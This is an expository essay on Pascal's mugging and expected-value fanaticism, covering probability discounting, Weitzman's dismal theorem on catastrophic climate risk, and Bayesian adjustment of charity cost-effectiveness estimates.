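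Another option is for the agent to ignore any possibility that conflicts with what they know, whatever its probability. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an essay on the website Utilitarianism.net, calls this knowledge-based discounting, and Frank Hong has explored a decision theory along these lines as an answer to the St Petersburg game. Someone who knows that the stranger is lying can ignore the quadrillion lives, and nobody has to choose a probability threshold.

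Fair lotteries are harder for knowledge-based discounting to handle. If people don't know that their ticket will lose, they can't ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning, and a large enough prize will still tempt them. If they do know it, they seem to know the same about every other ticket, even though one ticket will win. The approach therefore works better for doubtful promises than for coin tosses and dice rolls.

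### Barrett's and Birnbaum's defences

Barrett defends moderation, his term for rejecting fanaticism, and leans towards difference-making discounting. He responds to the problem of a sharp cut-off by arguing that the threshold is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Similarly, a slight drop never seems to make a probability negligible, yet some probabilities clearly are. On this view, the devil's trades rely on the same vagueness. Nicolaus Bernoulli had already noticed it in 1728, and Barrett adds that vagueness is normal elsewhere in ethics, such as in how many seconds a parent can look away from a child before it is negligent. The vagueness explains why every precise threshold seems arbitrary, but someone holding one of the devil's tickets still has to decide whether to trade.

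Difference-making discounting also answers the objection that choices here shouldn't depend on ancient Egypt or distant galaxies, because it leaves out whatever the agent can't affect. But it violates Stochastic Dominance. In the five-case example, suppose the lives elsewhere exist whatever the agent does, and a 1 in 5 chance is small enough to ignore. The agent then chooses to add one life for certain over the gamble, even though the gamble is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach some. Barrett finds the choice between these principles difficult and accepts that others may prefer tail discounting.

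His preferred version also creates a second money pump, which vagueness doesn't stop. Suppose someone with Buffon's threshold is certain to receive a million dollars. They are offered $50 to accept a 1 in 15,000 chance of losing the million. The expected loss is $67, but the probability is small enough to ignore, so they accept. Their new position then becomes the point of comparison, and they accept the same trade again. They now have a 1 in 7,500 chance of losing the million, which is large enough to count, and removing it is worth $133 to them. They will give up the $100 they have gained, and pay up to $33 more, to get back to where they started.

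*Against being fanatical* (Birnbaum 2025) avoids thresholds altogether. Birnbaum compares choosing a decision theory to drawing a curve through data points, where the points are our considered judgements about cases. A straight line is simpler, but we would accept a bend if the line missed an important point by enough. Similarly, a theory could require maximizing expected value except in cases like Pascal's mugging. Birnbaum expects the exception to be rare and to change little about charitable giving, since people sensibly act on small probabilities all the time, for instance by wearing seatbelts.

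This responds to the charge that exceptions are ad hoc. Birnbaum points out that moral philosophers already accept such exceptions, as when threshold deontologists follow rules until the consequences become bad enough. This doesn't solve the problem of the cut-off, and a commenter, dan.pandori, asked for a concrete decision that the method would change. Birnbaum replied that this depends on how much weight one gives to simplicity, and declined to specify the weight. Birnbaum also notes that only some ways of rejecting fanaticism, such as rounding small probabilities down to zero, lead to money pumps. Whether a list of exceptions avoids them depends on what is on the list. If it tells people to take the Safe box before the announcement and the Risky box after it, they will pay twice, just as the discounter does.

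## Climate catastrophe and Weitzman's dismal theorem

Anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities, or to act on them, has to know how small they are. In the St Petersburg game, the fair coin determines the probabilities, but economists have little evidence for estimating the chance that greenhouse gases will ruin the world economy. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that the estimation can itself produce a runaway expected value. Under assumptions that economists often make, his "dismal theorem" implies that society should give up an infinite amount of consumption today so that people about two centuries from now have a little more.

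### Why an unknown spread matters

Let C be future consumption after subtracting the damage from climate change, on a scale where today's consumption is 1. Weitzman starts with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

The number η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At η = 1, the logarithm, which is Bernoulli's function, replaces the formula. At η = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, utility is −1/C. It never rises above zero, however rich people become, but it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The St Petersburg game relies instead on utility having no upper limit.

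Marginal utility is the utility that a small extra unit of consumption adds, and for this function it equals C^(−η). With η = 2, an extra unit is worth a quarter as much to people twice as rich as we are, and 100 times as much to people with a tenth of our consumption. Today's marginal utility is 1, so expected marginal utility in the future tells us how many units are worth giving up now, at the margin, for one sure extra unit then. (Impatience would only multiply the answer by a constant.)

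The infinite result takes four steps.

1. Let Y be the natural logarithm of C, and suppose Y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If we know both, expected marginal utility is exp(−ημ + ½η²s²), which is always finite. With η = 2, μ = 1 and s = 0.5, consumption typically grows 2.7-fold and an extra future unit is worth 0.22 units today.
2. Now suppose we don't know s and must estimate it from n observations. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to 1/s^k. Only priors of this form are unaffected by the choice of measuring units, so statisticians often use them to represent ignorance.
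3. Averaging the normal curves over all the values s might have gives a Student-t distribution. Weitzman's formula gives it n + k − 1 degrees of freedom, although his text says n + k.
4. In the tail of this distribution, probability shrinks only as a power of the shortfall in Y, while marginal utility grows exponentially with it. The exponential eventually wins, so expected marginal utility is infinite.

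With ten observations, a spread of 0.5 and k = 1, the Student-t curve looks much like the normal curve near the middle. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that a normal variable lands more than three standard deviations above its mean 0.13% of the time, and the equivalent figure for this Student-t distribution is 0.67%. But the chance of landing at least ten spreads below the mean is about 1 in 1.3 million, compared with 1 in 10^23 for the normal curve. As consumption falls, each outcome contributes less to expected marginal utility until consumption reaches about 1/55 of today's level. Below that, the contributions grow again, and by 1/20,000 of today's level they are larger than the contribution of any ordinary outcome.

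More data postpones this turning point but never removes it. A steeper power in the prior doesn't remove it either, although that was enough to make the expected value of the stranger's offer finite in the opening example. The theorem also holds for many other shapes of distribution, and for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number.

John Geweke had already shown in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that under CRRA utility, small changes to distributions or prior information can determine whether expected utility exists. Millner explains in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) that Weitzman combined Geweke's point with Michael Schwarz's proof that an unknown scale parameter generally produces power-law tails.

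### A floor under consumption

The most obvious possible fault is a utility function that treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If a hit would reduce consumption to zero, CRRA utility with η above 1 implies that we should pay even if the chance of a hit is 10^−1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

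Weitzman agrees that something must limit the loss, and his version of the theorem includes a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derives this floor from the "value of a statistical life", which measures how much consumption people will trade for a small reduction in their risk of death. If that value is λ times annual consumption and η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Typical estimates of λ are around 100, which gives a floor of about 1%. The value of civilization should be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Under the theorem, expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does.

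The table applies different floors to the example with ten observations, holding marginal utility constant below the floor.

| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Value today of an extra future unit |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.28 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.47 |
| 1/100,000 | 2.4 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 35 |
| None | infinite |

A floor of 1/100 or 1/1,000 nearly removes the problem, because the chance that consumption falls below a hundredth of today's is only about 1 in 3.6 million. Weitzman considers a much more likely disaster, a civilization-ending catastrophe with probability q. If η = 2, the share of consumption worth paying to remove this risk is qλ/(1 + qλ). For q = 0.005, that is 33% if λ = 100, 83% if λ = 1,000 (the figure Weitzman reports) and 98% if λ = 10,000. Putting a finite value on civilization therefore removes the infinity, but at a risk of 1 in 200 the value chosen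 still largely determines the policy.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, limits marginal utility directly. In the paper's simple model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its level without warming. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution for T with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, each with about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of more than 20°C is 1 in 22,000 under the exponential distribution and 1 in 59 under the Pareto. Without a limit, expected marginal utility is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the Pareto. The table, calculated from Pindyck's formulas with η = 2, shows what happens if marginal utility stops rising at some temperature.

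| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63 |

With a limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions. It makes moderate warming more likely, with a 36% chance of more than 2°C against 23% for the fat tail, and the fat tail's extra risk of extreme heat no longer adds to the case. Pindyck concludes that whether the tail is fat doesn't by itself determine how much to spend. But the table also supports Weitzman's worry, since under the fat tail the answer depends on how much worse 100°C of warming is than 15°C, even though people could live in neither climate.

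Millner accepts that CRRA is unsuitable for catastrophes and proposes a broader family of functions, with harmonic absolute risk aversion, that can keep marginal utility finite at zero consumption. One simple member has marginal utility (C + 0.01)^(−2), which never exceeds 10,000. But Millner finds that when we combine different people's preferences, social welfare may have no lower bound even if everyone's utility is bounded, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

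A catastrophe would also change the size of the population. Millner points out that Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge the future by average utility, so a few destitute survivors count as much as billions of equally destitute people. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person's utility lies above or below a fixed level. This reduces the weight of a catastrophe that leaves few people alive.

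### Evidence about the tail

Someone who wants to keep the utility function can say the prior is at fault, because it gives weight to absurdly large values of s. The simplest correction is to rule out any s above some limit. The table shows the results for the ten observations, with no floor on consumption. The middle column gives the probability that s exceeds the limit if we don't impose it.

| Largest s allowed | Chance of a larger s | Value today of an extra future unit |
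|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 110 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1 in 52,000 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 in 2.6 million | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1 in 44 million | 46,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 400 million | about 200 billion |

Ten observations aren't enough to choose between limits of 3 and 4 on s, yet moving the limit from 3 to 4 multiplies the answer by more than 25,000. The limit therefore determines the result unless we have a physical reason for choosing it. At s = 3, for example, one standard deviation multiplies or divides consumption by 20, and if that were physically impossible, a limit of 2 would be easy to defend.

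A prior that fades gradually has a similar problem. Weitzman suggests that the infinity disappears if the prior falls faster than any power of s, but with normally distributed growth that isn't always enough. A prior proportional to e^(−s) falls that fast and still gives an infinite answer. A prior shaped like half a bell curve, exp(−s²/2w²), gives a finite answer if its width w is below 1/η and an infinite one if w is above it. With η = 2, the answer is finite at a width of 0.49 and infinite at 0.51.

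Nordhaus prefers to look for physical and historical limits. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he had argued that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. The 2010 paper adds evidence about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had averaged the upper tails of 22 studies behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report and put the chance of more than 7°C at about 5%. After allowing for warming soils releasing more greenhouse gases, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

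Nordhaus objects that averaging tails wastes information. Combining the data behind a precise estimate and a vague one gives a result at least as precise as the better of the two, but averaging their tails gives a result whose precision is somewhere in between. Nordhaus also uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to derive an upper bound on climate sensitivity. Warming releases carbon dioxide, so the historical correlation between the two exaggerates how much warming the gas causes. The correlation implies about 11°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, and Nordhaus suggests ruling out anything above about 12°C.

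Weitzman had already replied to the point about averaging in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He regards the studies as different models, so he doesn't think we can pool them like repeated measurements of one quantity. He would still find the tail disturbing if the 5% were really 2%. He also argues that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the loss of welfare, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. For example, at 10°C, Nordhaus's DICE model projects a 19% loss of consumption, while the formula in Pindyck's paper gives 91%.

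Nordhaus estimates the tail of economic losses from ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Among falls of more than about 15%, the chance of output dropping below a fraction c of its earlier level is roughly proportional to c^4.2. For falls of more than 70%, the exponent is about 2.4, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Because these exponents describe cumulative probabilities, expected marginal utility is finite if the exponent is greater than the risk aversion η. With an exponent of 3, it would therefore diverge once η reached 3, though Nordhaus says η would have to be at least 4.

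With η = 2 the sum converges on either estimate. But Pindyck cites a range of 1.5 to 4 for η, so the evidence from the worst disasters is less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. That evidence also comes from individual countries, which could trade with and get help from the rest of the world. Weitzman thinks no past experience is a good guide here. Over 800,000 years, atmospheric carbon dioxide varied between about 180 and 280 parts per million (ppm) and never rose by more than 25 ppm in a thousand years. By 2009 it had reached 385 ppm, and he put the rise over the previous decade at 25 ppm.

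Thin-tailed estimates lead to much milder conclusions. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2012) fitted thin-tailed distributions to published studies of warming and its economic effects. He found that limiting warming was generally worth less than 2% of consumption, unless the parameters were extreme or the temperature distribution shifted substantially. This is compatible with Weitzman's argument, because a distribution that fits the central estimates equally well could have a much fatter tail.

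### What an infinite price implies for policy

An infinite value for the first extra unit of future consumption doesn't mean that society should give up everything, an objection Millner credits to John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and to Larry Karp. If we can send a guaranteed amount to the future, that amount puts a floor under future consumption, and the value of sending more becomes finite. In the example with ten observations, the best transfer is less than one ten-thousandth of today's consumption, because a floor of that size already reduces the value of another unit to below 0.47.

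Millner replies that climate policy can't deliver consumption with certainty. Spending on lower emissions changes the probabilities, but it may leave a fat tail behind. Suppose the probability density of warming falls like T^(−g) at high temperatures, and consumption falls like T^(−γ). Expected utility is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

A standard model of climate feedbacks gives g = 2, and DICE has γ = 2, so expected loss is infinite whenever η is 1.5 or more. With the steeper damages Weitzman proposed in 2010 (γ of about 6.7), the threshold falls to about 1.15. If no affordable policy raises g enough, every policy has an infinite expected loss, and expected utility can't rank them. This is a stronger objection to cost-benefit analysis than the original theorem, which doesn't model policies, but it still assumes that utility has no lower bound.

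Ignoring small probabilities would restore a finite answer, but that answer depends far more on the threshold than it did in the St Petersburg game. If we discard the worst outcomes in the example up to a total probability of 1 in 10,000, Buffon's threshold, an extra future unit is worth 0.27 units today. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, it is worth about 5 × 10^20. Weitzman rejects such cut-offs in climate economics because they discard the part of the distribution that may matter most.

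Weitzman's own recommendation is more modest than the theorem might suggest. He doesn't want society to spend all its income on the climate, and he places himself between economists who would abandon cost-benefit analysis and those who would treat the tail as just another parameter to estimate. He thinks analysts should try many assumptions about extreme damage and tell policymakers when the results depend on them. He also wants more research on extreme outcomes and on emergency measures such as geoengineering. Weitzman (2011) says he is far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities. This modest version of his argument is easier to defend, because the results remain sensitive to unknown tails even after the model is changed to eliminate the infinity.

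Waiting for better evidence is a partial answer, since governments could change course if warming turned out to be severe. Weitzman doubts they could do so in time. By his figures, about 35% of any carbon dioxide we add to the atmosphere is still there after a century, and 20% after a thousand years.

Preventing climate catastrophe also competes for resources with preventing other disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism. Pindyck imagines twelve catastrophes, each of which would be worth 10% of output to prevent if it were the only one. Society can't spend 120% of its output, so it has to compare them, and infinite expected losses would make that impossible. Weitzman compares them by how much we know about each. He considers a large asteroid impact less worrying because records of orbits and past collisions show that its probability is very low. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics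 of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, likewise concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

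## Charity estimates and the errors in them

Donors who compare charities face a smaller version of Weitzman's problem, because they also rely on rough estimates of effects that are hard to observe. These estimates can be badly wrong. A major global health report funded by the Gates Foundation estimated that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life, making it one of the most cost-effective treatments in medicine. The charity evaluator GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet and found five errors, including counting every child at risk of cognitive impairment as impaired. According to GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, correcting all five raised the estimate to $326.43, almost a hundredfold.

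Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, thinks donors should distrust very high estimates even if nobody has made a mistake of this kind. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011), he argues that donors should combine each estimate with a prior about how much good such actions usually do. Highly effective actions are rare, so a very high but rough estimate is more likely to reflect a large error about an ordinary charity than an extraordinary charity.

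One of his examples compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second is the safer choice. A beer-rating website handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the site average, to each beer's real ones. By that formula the restaurants would score 3.97 and 4.70.

Picking the option with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose ten charities each do 1 unit of good, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 2.5 on average, so a donor who funds that charity should expect to be disappointed. This is the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) treats Karnofsky's adjustment as a proposed solution, although Karnofsky didn't mention the curse by name.

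### Why a larger promise can be worth less

Let θ be the true value of an action. The donor's prior for θ is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimate x equals θ plus a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation τ. By Bayes's rule, the probability density of θ given the estimate is proportional to

exp(−(θ − μ)²/2σ²) × exp(−(x − θ)²/2τ²)

This product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where (θ − μ)/σ² = (x − θ)/τ². Solving for θ gives

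posterior mean = (μ/σ² + x/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

The best estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for GiveWell, illustrates this with men's heights, assuming a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3. If a measurement with an error of 30 inches gives 100 inches for one man and 20 for another, the best estimates of their heights are 69.3 and 68.5 inches.

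Karnofsky applies the formula to a mugger who promises to do, or refrain from doing, something enormous. He measures value in standard deviations of the prior, so μ = 0 and σ = 1. The mugger's claim has an estimated value of X, but the estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so τ is also X. The posterior mean is then

(X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(1 + X²)

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 is worth 0.1 and a claim of 100 is worth 0.01. Beyond 1, the value of the mugger's promise falls as the amount promised rises. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common practice of multiplying a doubtful estimate by some small number. Under that practice, someone who is 99.99% sure that a claim of a million is baseless still values it at 100, while the formula gives a value of one millionth.

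More evidence can make a large claim credible, but it takes a lot. If n independent estimates all give X, each with an error of X, the posterior mean is nX/(n + X²). Raising the posterior mean to half the claimed value therefore takes X² estimates, which is 100 for a claim of 10 and 10,000 for a claim of 100.

Toby Ord pointed out in a comment on the post that the formula changes the inputs to the expected-value calculation but not the rule. Karnofsky himself doubts that donors can usually write down a reliable prior. He would rather they trust intuition and look for several unrelated reasons to believe a claim.

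Large promises lose value here only because the error grows in step with the claim. If the error stayed at 10 whatever the mugger said, the posterior mean would be X/101, and a large enough promise would again have the higher expected value.

### Priors with fatter tails

Charities differ by factors of ten or a hundred, so it is more natural to measure both their effects and the errors on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the logarithm of an action's value has a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude, and the estimate has an error of τ orders of magnitude. The same formula, applied to logarithms, turns a claim of X into a posterior median of

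X^w, where w = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.8, w is 0.61, so multiplying a claim by 1,000 multiplies the adjusted estimate by about 67. The prior shrinks large claims heavily, but a larger claim always produces a larger estimate.

A power-law prior reduces large claims even less. The chance that an action's value exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−α), so each tenfold increase in x divides the chance by the same factor, whether x is a thousand or 10^39. Every large claim therefore gets the same correction. With τ in natural-logarithm units, the correction divides the claim by exp((α − ½)τ²). For α = 1.5 and an error of 0.8 orders of magnitude, it divides the claim by about 30.

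Dickens (2016) compared the two kinds of prior by applying them to real causes in *On Priors*. He set the value of giving cash to poor households at 1, and used estimates of 11 for malaria nets, 20,000 for a campaign for farm animals and 10^40 for reducing the risk of human extinction. The table shows the expected value of the last three after each adjustment. The last two columns use an error of 0.8 orders of magnitude. The normal column uses Karnofsky's formula, with one standard deviation of the prior as its unit.

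| Claim | Normal prior, error as large as the claim | Lognormal prior (σ = 1) | Power-law prior (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.09 | 12 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 | 1,180 | 743 |
| 10^40 | 10^-40 | 7 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^38 |

Dickens's lognormal figures are medians, and the means given here are 2.8 times as large. The lognormal prior slightly raises the claimed value of 11 because the prior's mean is about 14.

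In a remark quoted in the LessWrong reply to his post, Karnofsky argued that his conclusions should hold under most power laws. He thought this depended on whether the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. This is the condition for the prior's expected value to be finite, and the power law in the table meets it, but it reduces a claim of 10^40 only to 3 × 10^38. He could fairly object that 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six, is far too small an error for such a claim. Dickens thinks two orders of magnitude is about right for extinction risk, but an error that large still leaves an estimate of 6 × 10^30.

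Dickens prefers the lognormal prior, partly because one of his power-law priors implied that a dollar spent on AI safety does as much good as $94 quadrillion in cash transfers, which he can't believe. He admits that choosing a prior by its results is a bit circular. The estimate also depends heavily on which lognormal prior is used. With an error of two orders of magnitude, the claim of 10^40 has a posterior median of 225 if the prior's σ is 0.5, 100 million if it is 1 and 250 trillion if it is 1.5.

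Data can help us estimate the ordinary part of the range, but not the shape of the tail at 10^40. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* (2025), Dickens finds that estimates for 93 global health interventions fit a power law, though a lognormal distribution might fit too. Simulations suggest that the true values have a thinner tail than the estimates, as one would expect if errors produced some of the highest figures.

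Carl Shulman, commenting on *On Priors*, recommended a mixture of priors whose weights change with the evidence. This is sensible, but it favours the prior with the fattest tail. A claim of 10^40 is more than 30 standard deviations out under the lognormal prior in the table, so it is vastly more probable under the power law. Taking the claim at face value as an estimate would shift nearly all the weight to the power law, even if the power law started with a weight of one in a trillion.

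### What experience can rule out

Karnofsky says that the prior comes from "life experience", meaning the observed results of past actions. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013), a reply posted on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that experience can't justify a prior that confident. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, paid for the reply and had an obvious interest in the answer.

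Kaas accepts the basic logic and gives a simple case. An invention has a 50% chance of being worth 1, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and otherwise no value. An analyst who is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random, says it is worth 100. That makes a value of 100 four times as probable relative to the others, but it still contributes only 0.04 to the expected value, while a value of 1 contributes 0.5. This result depends almost entirely on the prior. If a value of 100 had started with a 1 in 100 chance, it would contribute about eight times as much as a value of 1.

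A normal prior is far more extreme than 1 in 10,000. If it is centred on zero, it makes a value ten standard deviations out about 10^22 times less probable than zero. An estimate with a standard error as large as the claimed value can't overcome this, since it favours that value over zero by a factor of only 1.65. Kaas imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if we can prevent the loss of an astronomically large future, and is otherwise fair. Most people would change their minds after a few dozen heads. The normal prior would require 73 heads in a row just to make a claim ten standard deviations out as probable as zero, and more than 7,200 for a claim 100 standard deviations out.

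Such priors have also failed in the past. Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, notes that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. A normal prior gives a charity less than one chance in hundreds of billions of being more than seven standard deviations above the median. Shulman adds that if no charity can be immensely effective, and preventing extinction would be immensely effective whenever humanity has a long future, we could infer without any investigation that humanity has no such future.

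Everyday experience is also a poor sample, because nobody has watched the effects of their own actions for longer than a lifetime. Kaas compares it to seeing a million white swans in the northern hemisphere, which doesn't justify odds of a million to one that the first swan in the southern hemisphere will be white. Karnofsky had a better argument from history, that few of the many schemes that promised enormous value have delivered it. Kaas thinks this is only moderate evidence. Ten schemes that each had a 10% chance of success would all fail 35% of the time.

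Kaas's main example is asteroid tracking, where the figures are unusually reliable. An impact large enough to cause extinction happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. With ten billion people at risk, ruling out an impact for a century saves 10,000 lives on average. A tracking programme did roughly this for $100 million, or $10,000 per life, compared with about $1,000 per life for the best international aid. Aid is therefore the better use of money if only the present generation counts, but tracking does as well if preserving humanity's whole future is about ten times as important as saving everyone now alive.

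The estimate for AI risk is shakier. Kaas cites a talk in which Anna Salamon estimated that research saves eight lives per dollar, counting only people already alive. A donor would have to give that estimate less than one chance in 8,000 of being right to prefer aid. That is a lot of doubt, but the deworming spreadsheet was wrong by a factor of nearly 100, and two errors of that size would be enough to make aid the better choice.

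A thinner tail does not settle the matter either. Kaas considers a power law with α = 1.5 for the number of lives saved per million dollars, with a minimum of ten. One charity in a thousand then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The larger claim is 100 times as valuable and 1,000 times less probable, so it needs evidence only ten times as strong to match the smaller one in expected value. Ordinary evidence can overcome longer odds than this, as when someone sees an acquaintance abroad and recognizes them.

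In a comment on the reply, Nick Beckstead read Karnofsky as rejecting only appeals to speculative calculations, and noted that GiveWell treated global catastrophic risks as a priority. On that reading, the two sides mostly agree. Kaas's arguments succeed against a normal prior based on daily life, but they don't show that any particular estimate deserves trust.

### Planning for mistaken probabilities

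The probability may be the least reliable part of an estimate. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) discusses a complaint by the journalist Dylan Matthews that nobody understands AI risk well enough to know whether a charity reduces it by one part in 10^17 or by a far smaller amount. If people misjudge such probabilities, perhaps they should correct for the error.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) explores this through a dialogue between Pascal, who has just lost his wallet to a mugger, and his friend Arnauld. Pascal values each day of happy life equally and his wallet at one day. The mugger asked Pascal how likely he thought it was that the mugger would keep his word, then offered enough days to make the deal attractive at that probability. Pascal expects to meet more muggers tomorrow and wants a plan that allows for his own mistakes.

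In a warm-up case, half of all muggers have a 10^-16 probability of being honest and half have a 10^-20 probability, but Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. Each mugger offers him an expected 50% return on a stake worth one day, calculated from his guess. If Pascal guesses 10^-16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. The average probability of honesty is about 5 × 10^-17, so this offer is worth only 0.75 of a day and he should refuse. If he guesses 10^-20, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to accept offers only from the muggers he trusts least.

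Pascal objects that he should ignore a random guess. Arnauld agrees, but replies that real impressions carry some information and that Pascal may misjudge how much. The more realistic model uses base-10 log odds, which for tiny probabilities almost equal the logarithm of the probability. The true log odds have a normal prior with mean −16 and standard deviation 2, and Pascal's estimates have a normal error with standard deviation 3.

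Such an error is as likely to make the estimate ten times too low as ten times too high, but the two don't cancel out. The average of 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14 is 3.7 × 10^-15, well above the middle figure. With Pascal's larger errors and a true probability of 10^-16, about one estimate in 740 will be above 10^-7, and these alone make the average estimate over a million times too high. Russell concludes that decision-makers have a principled reason to scale down their estimates of long shots.

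According to the paper, Pascal should cut an estimate of 10^-12 by a factor of 225 and raise one of 10^-20 about 1,500-fold. These factors are wrong because they follow only if the variance remaining in the true log odds after Pascal makes his estimate is 13/36, the inverse of the correct value, 36/13. The table gives both versions.

| Pascal's estimate | Correction in the paper | Correction the model implies |
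|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | cut 5,000-fold | cut 9-fold |
| 10^-12 | cut 225-fold | raised 2.6-fold |
| 10^-20 | raised 1,500-fold | raised 900,000-fold |

Corrected this way, the model gives Pascal less reason to refuse the mugger. The typical mugger has a probability of 10^-16 of being honest, but the average probability is 4 × 10^-12, because a few relatively credible muggers account for most of it. The model adjusts each estimate towards that average, so it lowers only the roughly one in ten estimates that are above 4 × 10^-12 and raises the rest. Pascal should turn down an apparent hundredfold return only if he estimates the probability that the mugger is honest at above about three in a billion.

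Russell's warning about overestimates still applies to the highest estimates, and a donor who surveys many speculative projects and funds the most promising is likely to pick a project with one of those estimates. The plan also still treats a surprisingly low estimate as a sign that Pascal has been too pessimistic, which was the odd feature of the warm-up case.

Both versions of the correction still allow fanaticism. Each multiplies every probability by some positive number, so the result is never zero, and a large enough reward can still make up for the low probability. Wider errors would only change how large that reward must be. Karnofsky's formula avoids this because its error grows with the promised reward, whereas Pascal's errors concern the mugger's honesty and don't depend on how many days the mugger offers.

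After the correction, an estimate of 10^-12 becomes 2.6 × 10^-12, and Pascal should hand over his wallet for any promise of more than 380 billion happy days, or about a billion years. A mugger who knows this can still get the wallet by promising two billion years.

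## A mugger who can always promise more

Russell's Pascal loses his wallet to a trick from Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring Pascal 100 livres tomorrow in exchange for the 10 in his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what Pascal is carrying. Pascal replies that he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

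The mugger then claims magical powers that can provide any finite number of happy days. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion. The mugger asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this, the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 days, and Pascal values his wallet at one day, so he hands it over.

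Pascal loses because he has to state his probability first. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) compares the deal to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher one wins, which few people would play if they had to go first. Once Pascal has said one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger wins by naming any number of days above 10 quadrillion. Pascal can no longer give the reply that worked for the 20,000 livres, because his answer was the chance that the mugger would keep every possible promise, and the chance that he would keep a particular one can't be lower than that.

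Pascal would keep his wallet if his utility had a low enough upper bound. He would also keep it if he ignored probabilities below Monton's threshold, though a mugger ten times as credible would still get the wallet. But Pascal is committed to unbounded utility and to maximizing expected utility, so he can change only the probabilities.

### A probability that falls as the promise grows

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) rewrites the conversation from the question about "any promise" onwards. In this version, the mugger concedes that the promise itself is new information, which may lower Pascal's probability. Bayes's rule allows this, because it only requires Pascal's probability beforehand to equal the average of his probabilities after each promise the mugger might make, weighted by how likely he thinks each promise is. If he thinks a modest promise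 and a vast one are equally likely, 10^-16 could rise to 2 × 10^-16 after the modest one and fall to almost nothing after the vast one. Bostrom's Pascal still uses 10^-16 after hearing a promise of 10^18 days, and the story gives no reason why he should.

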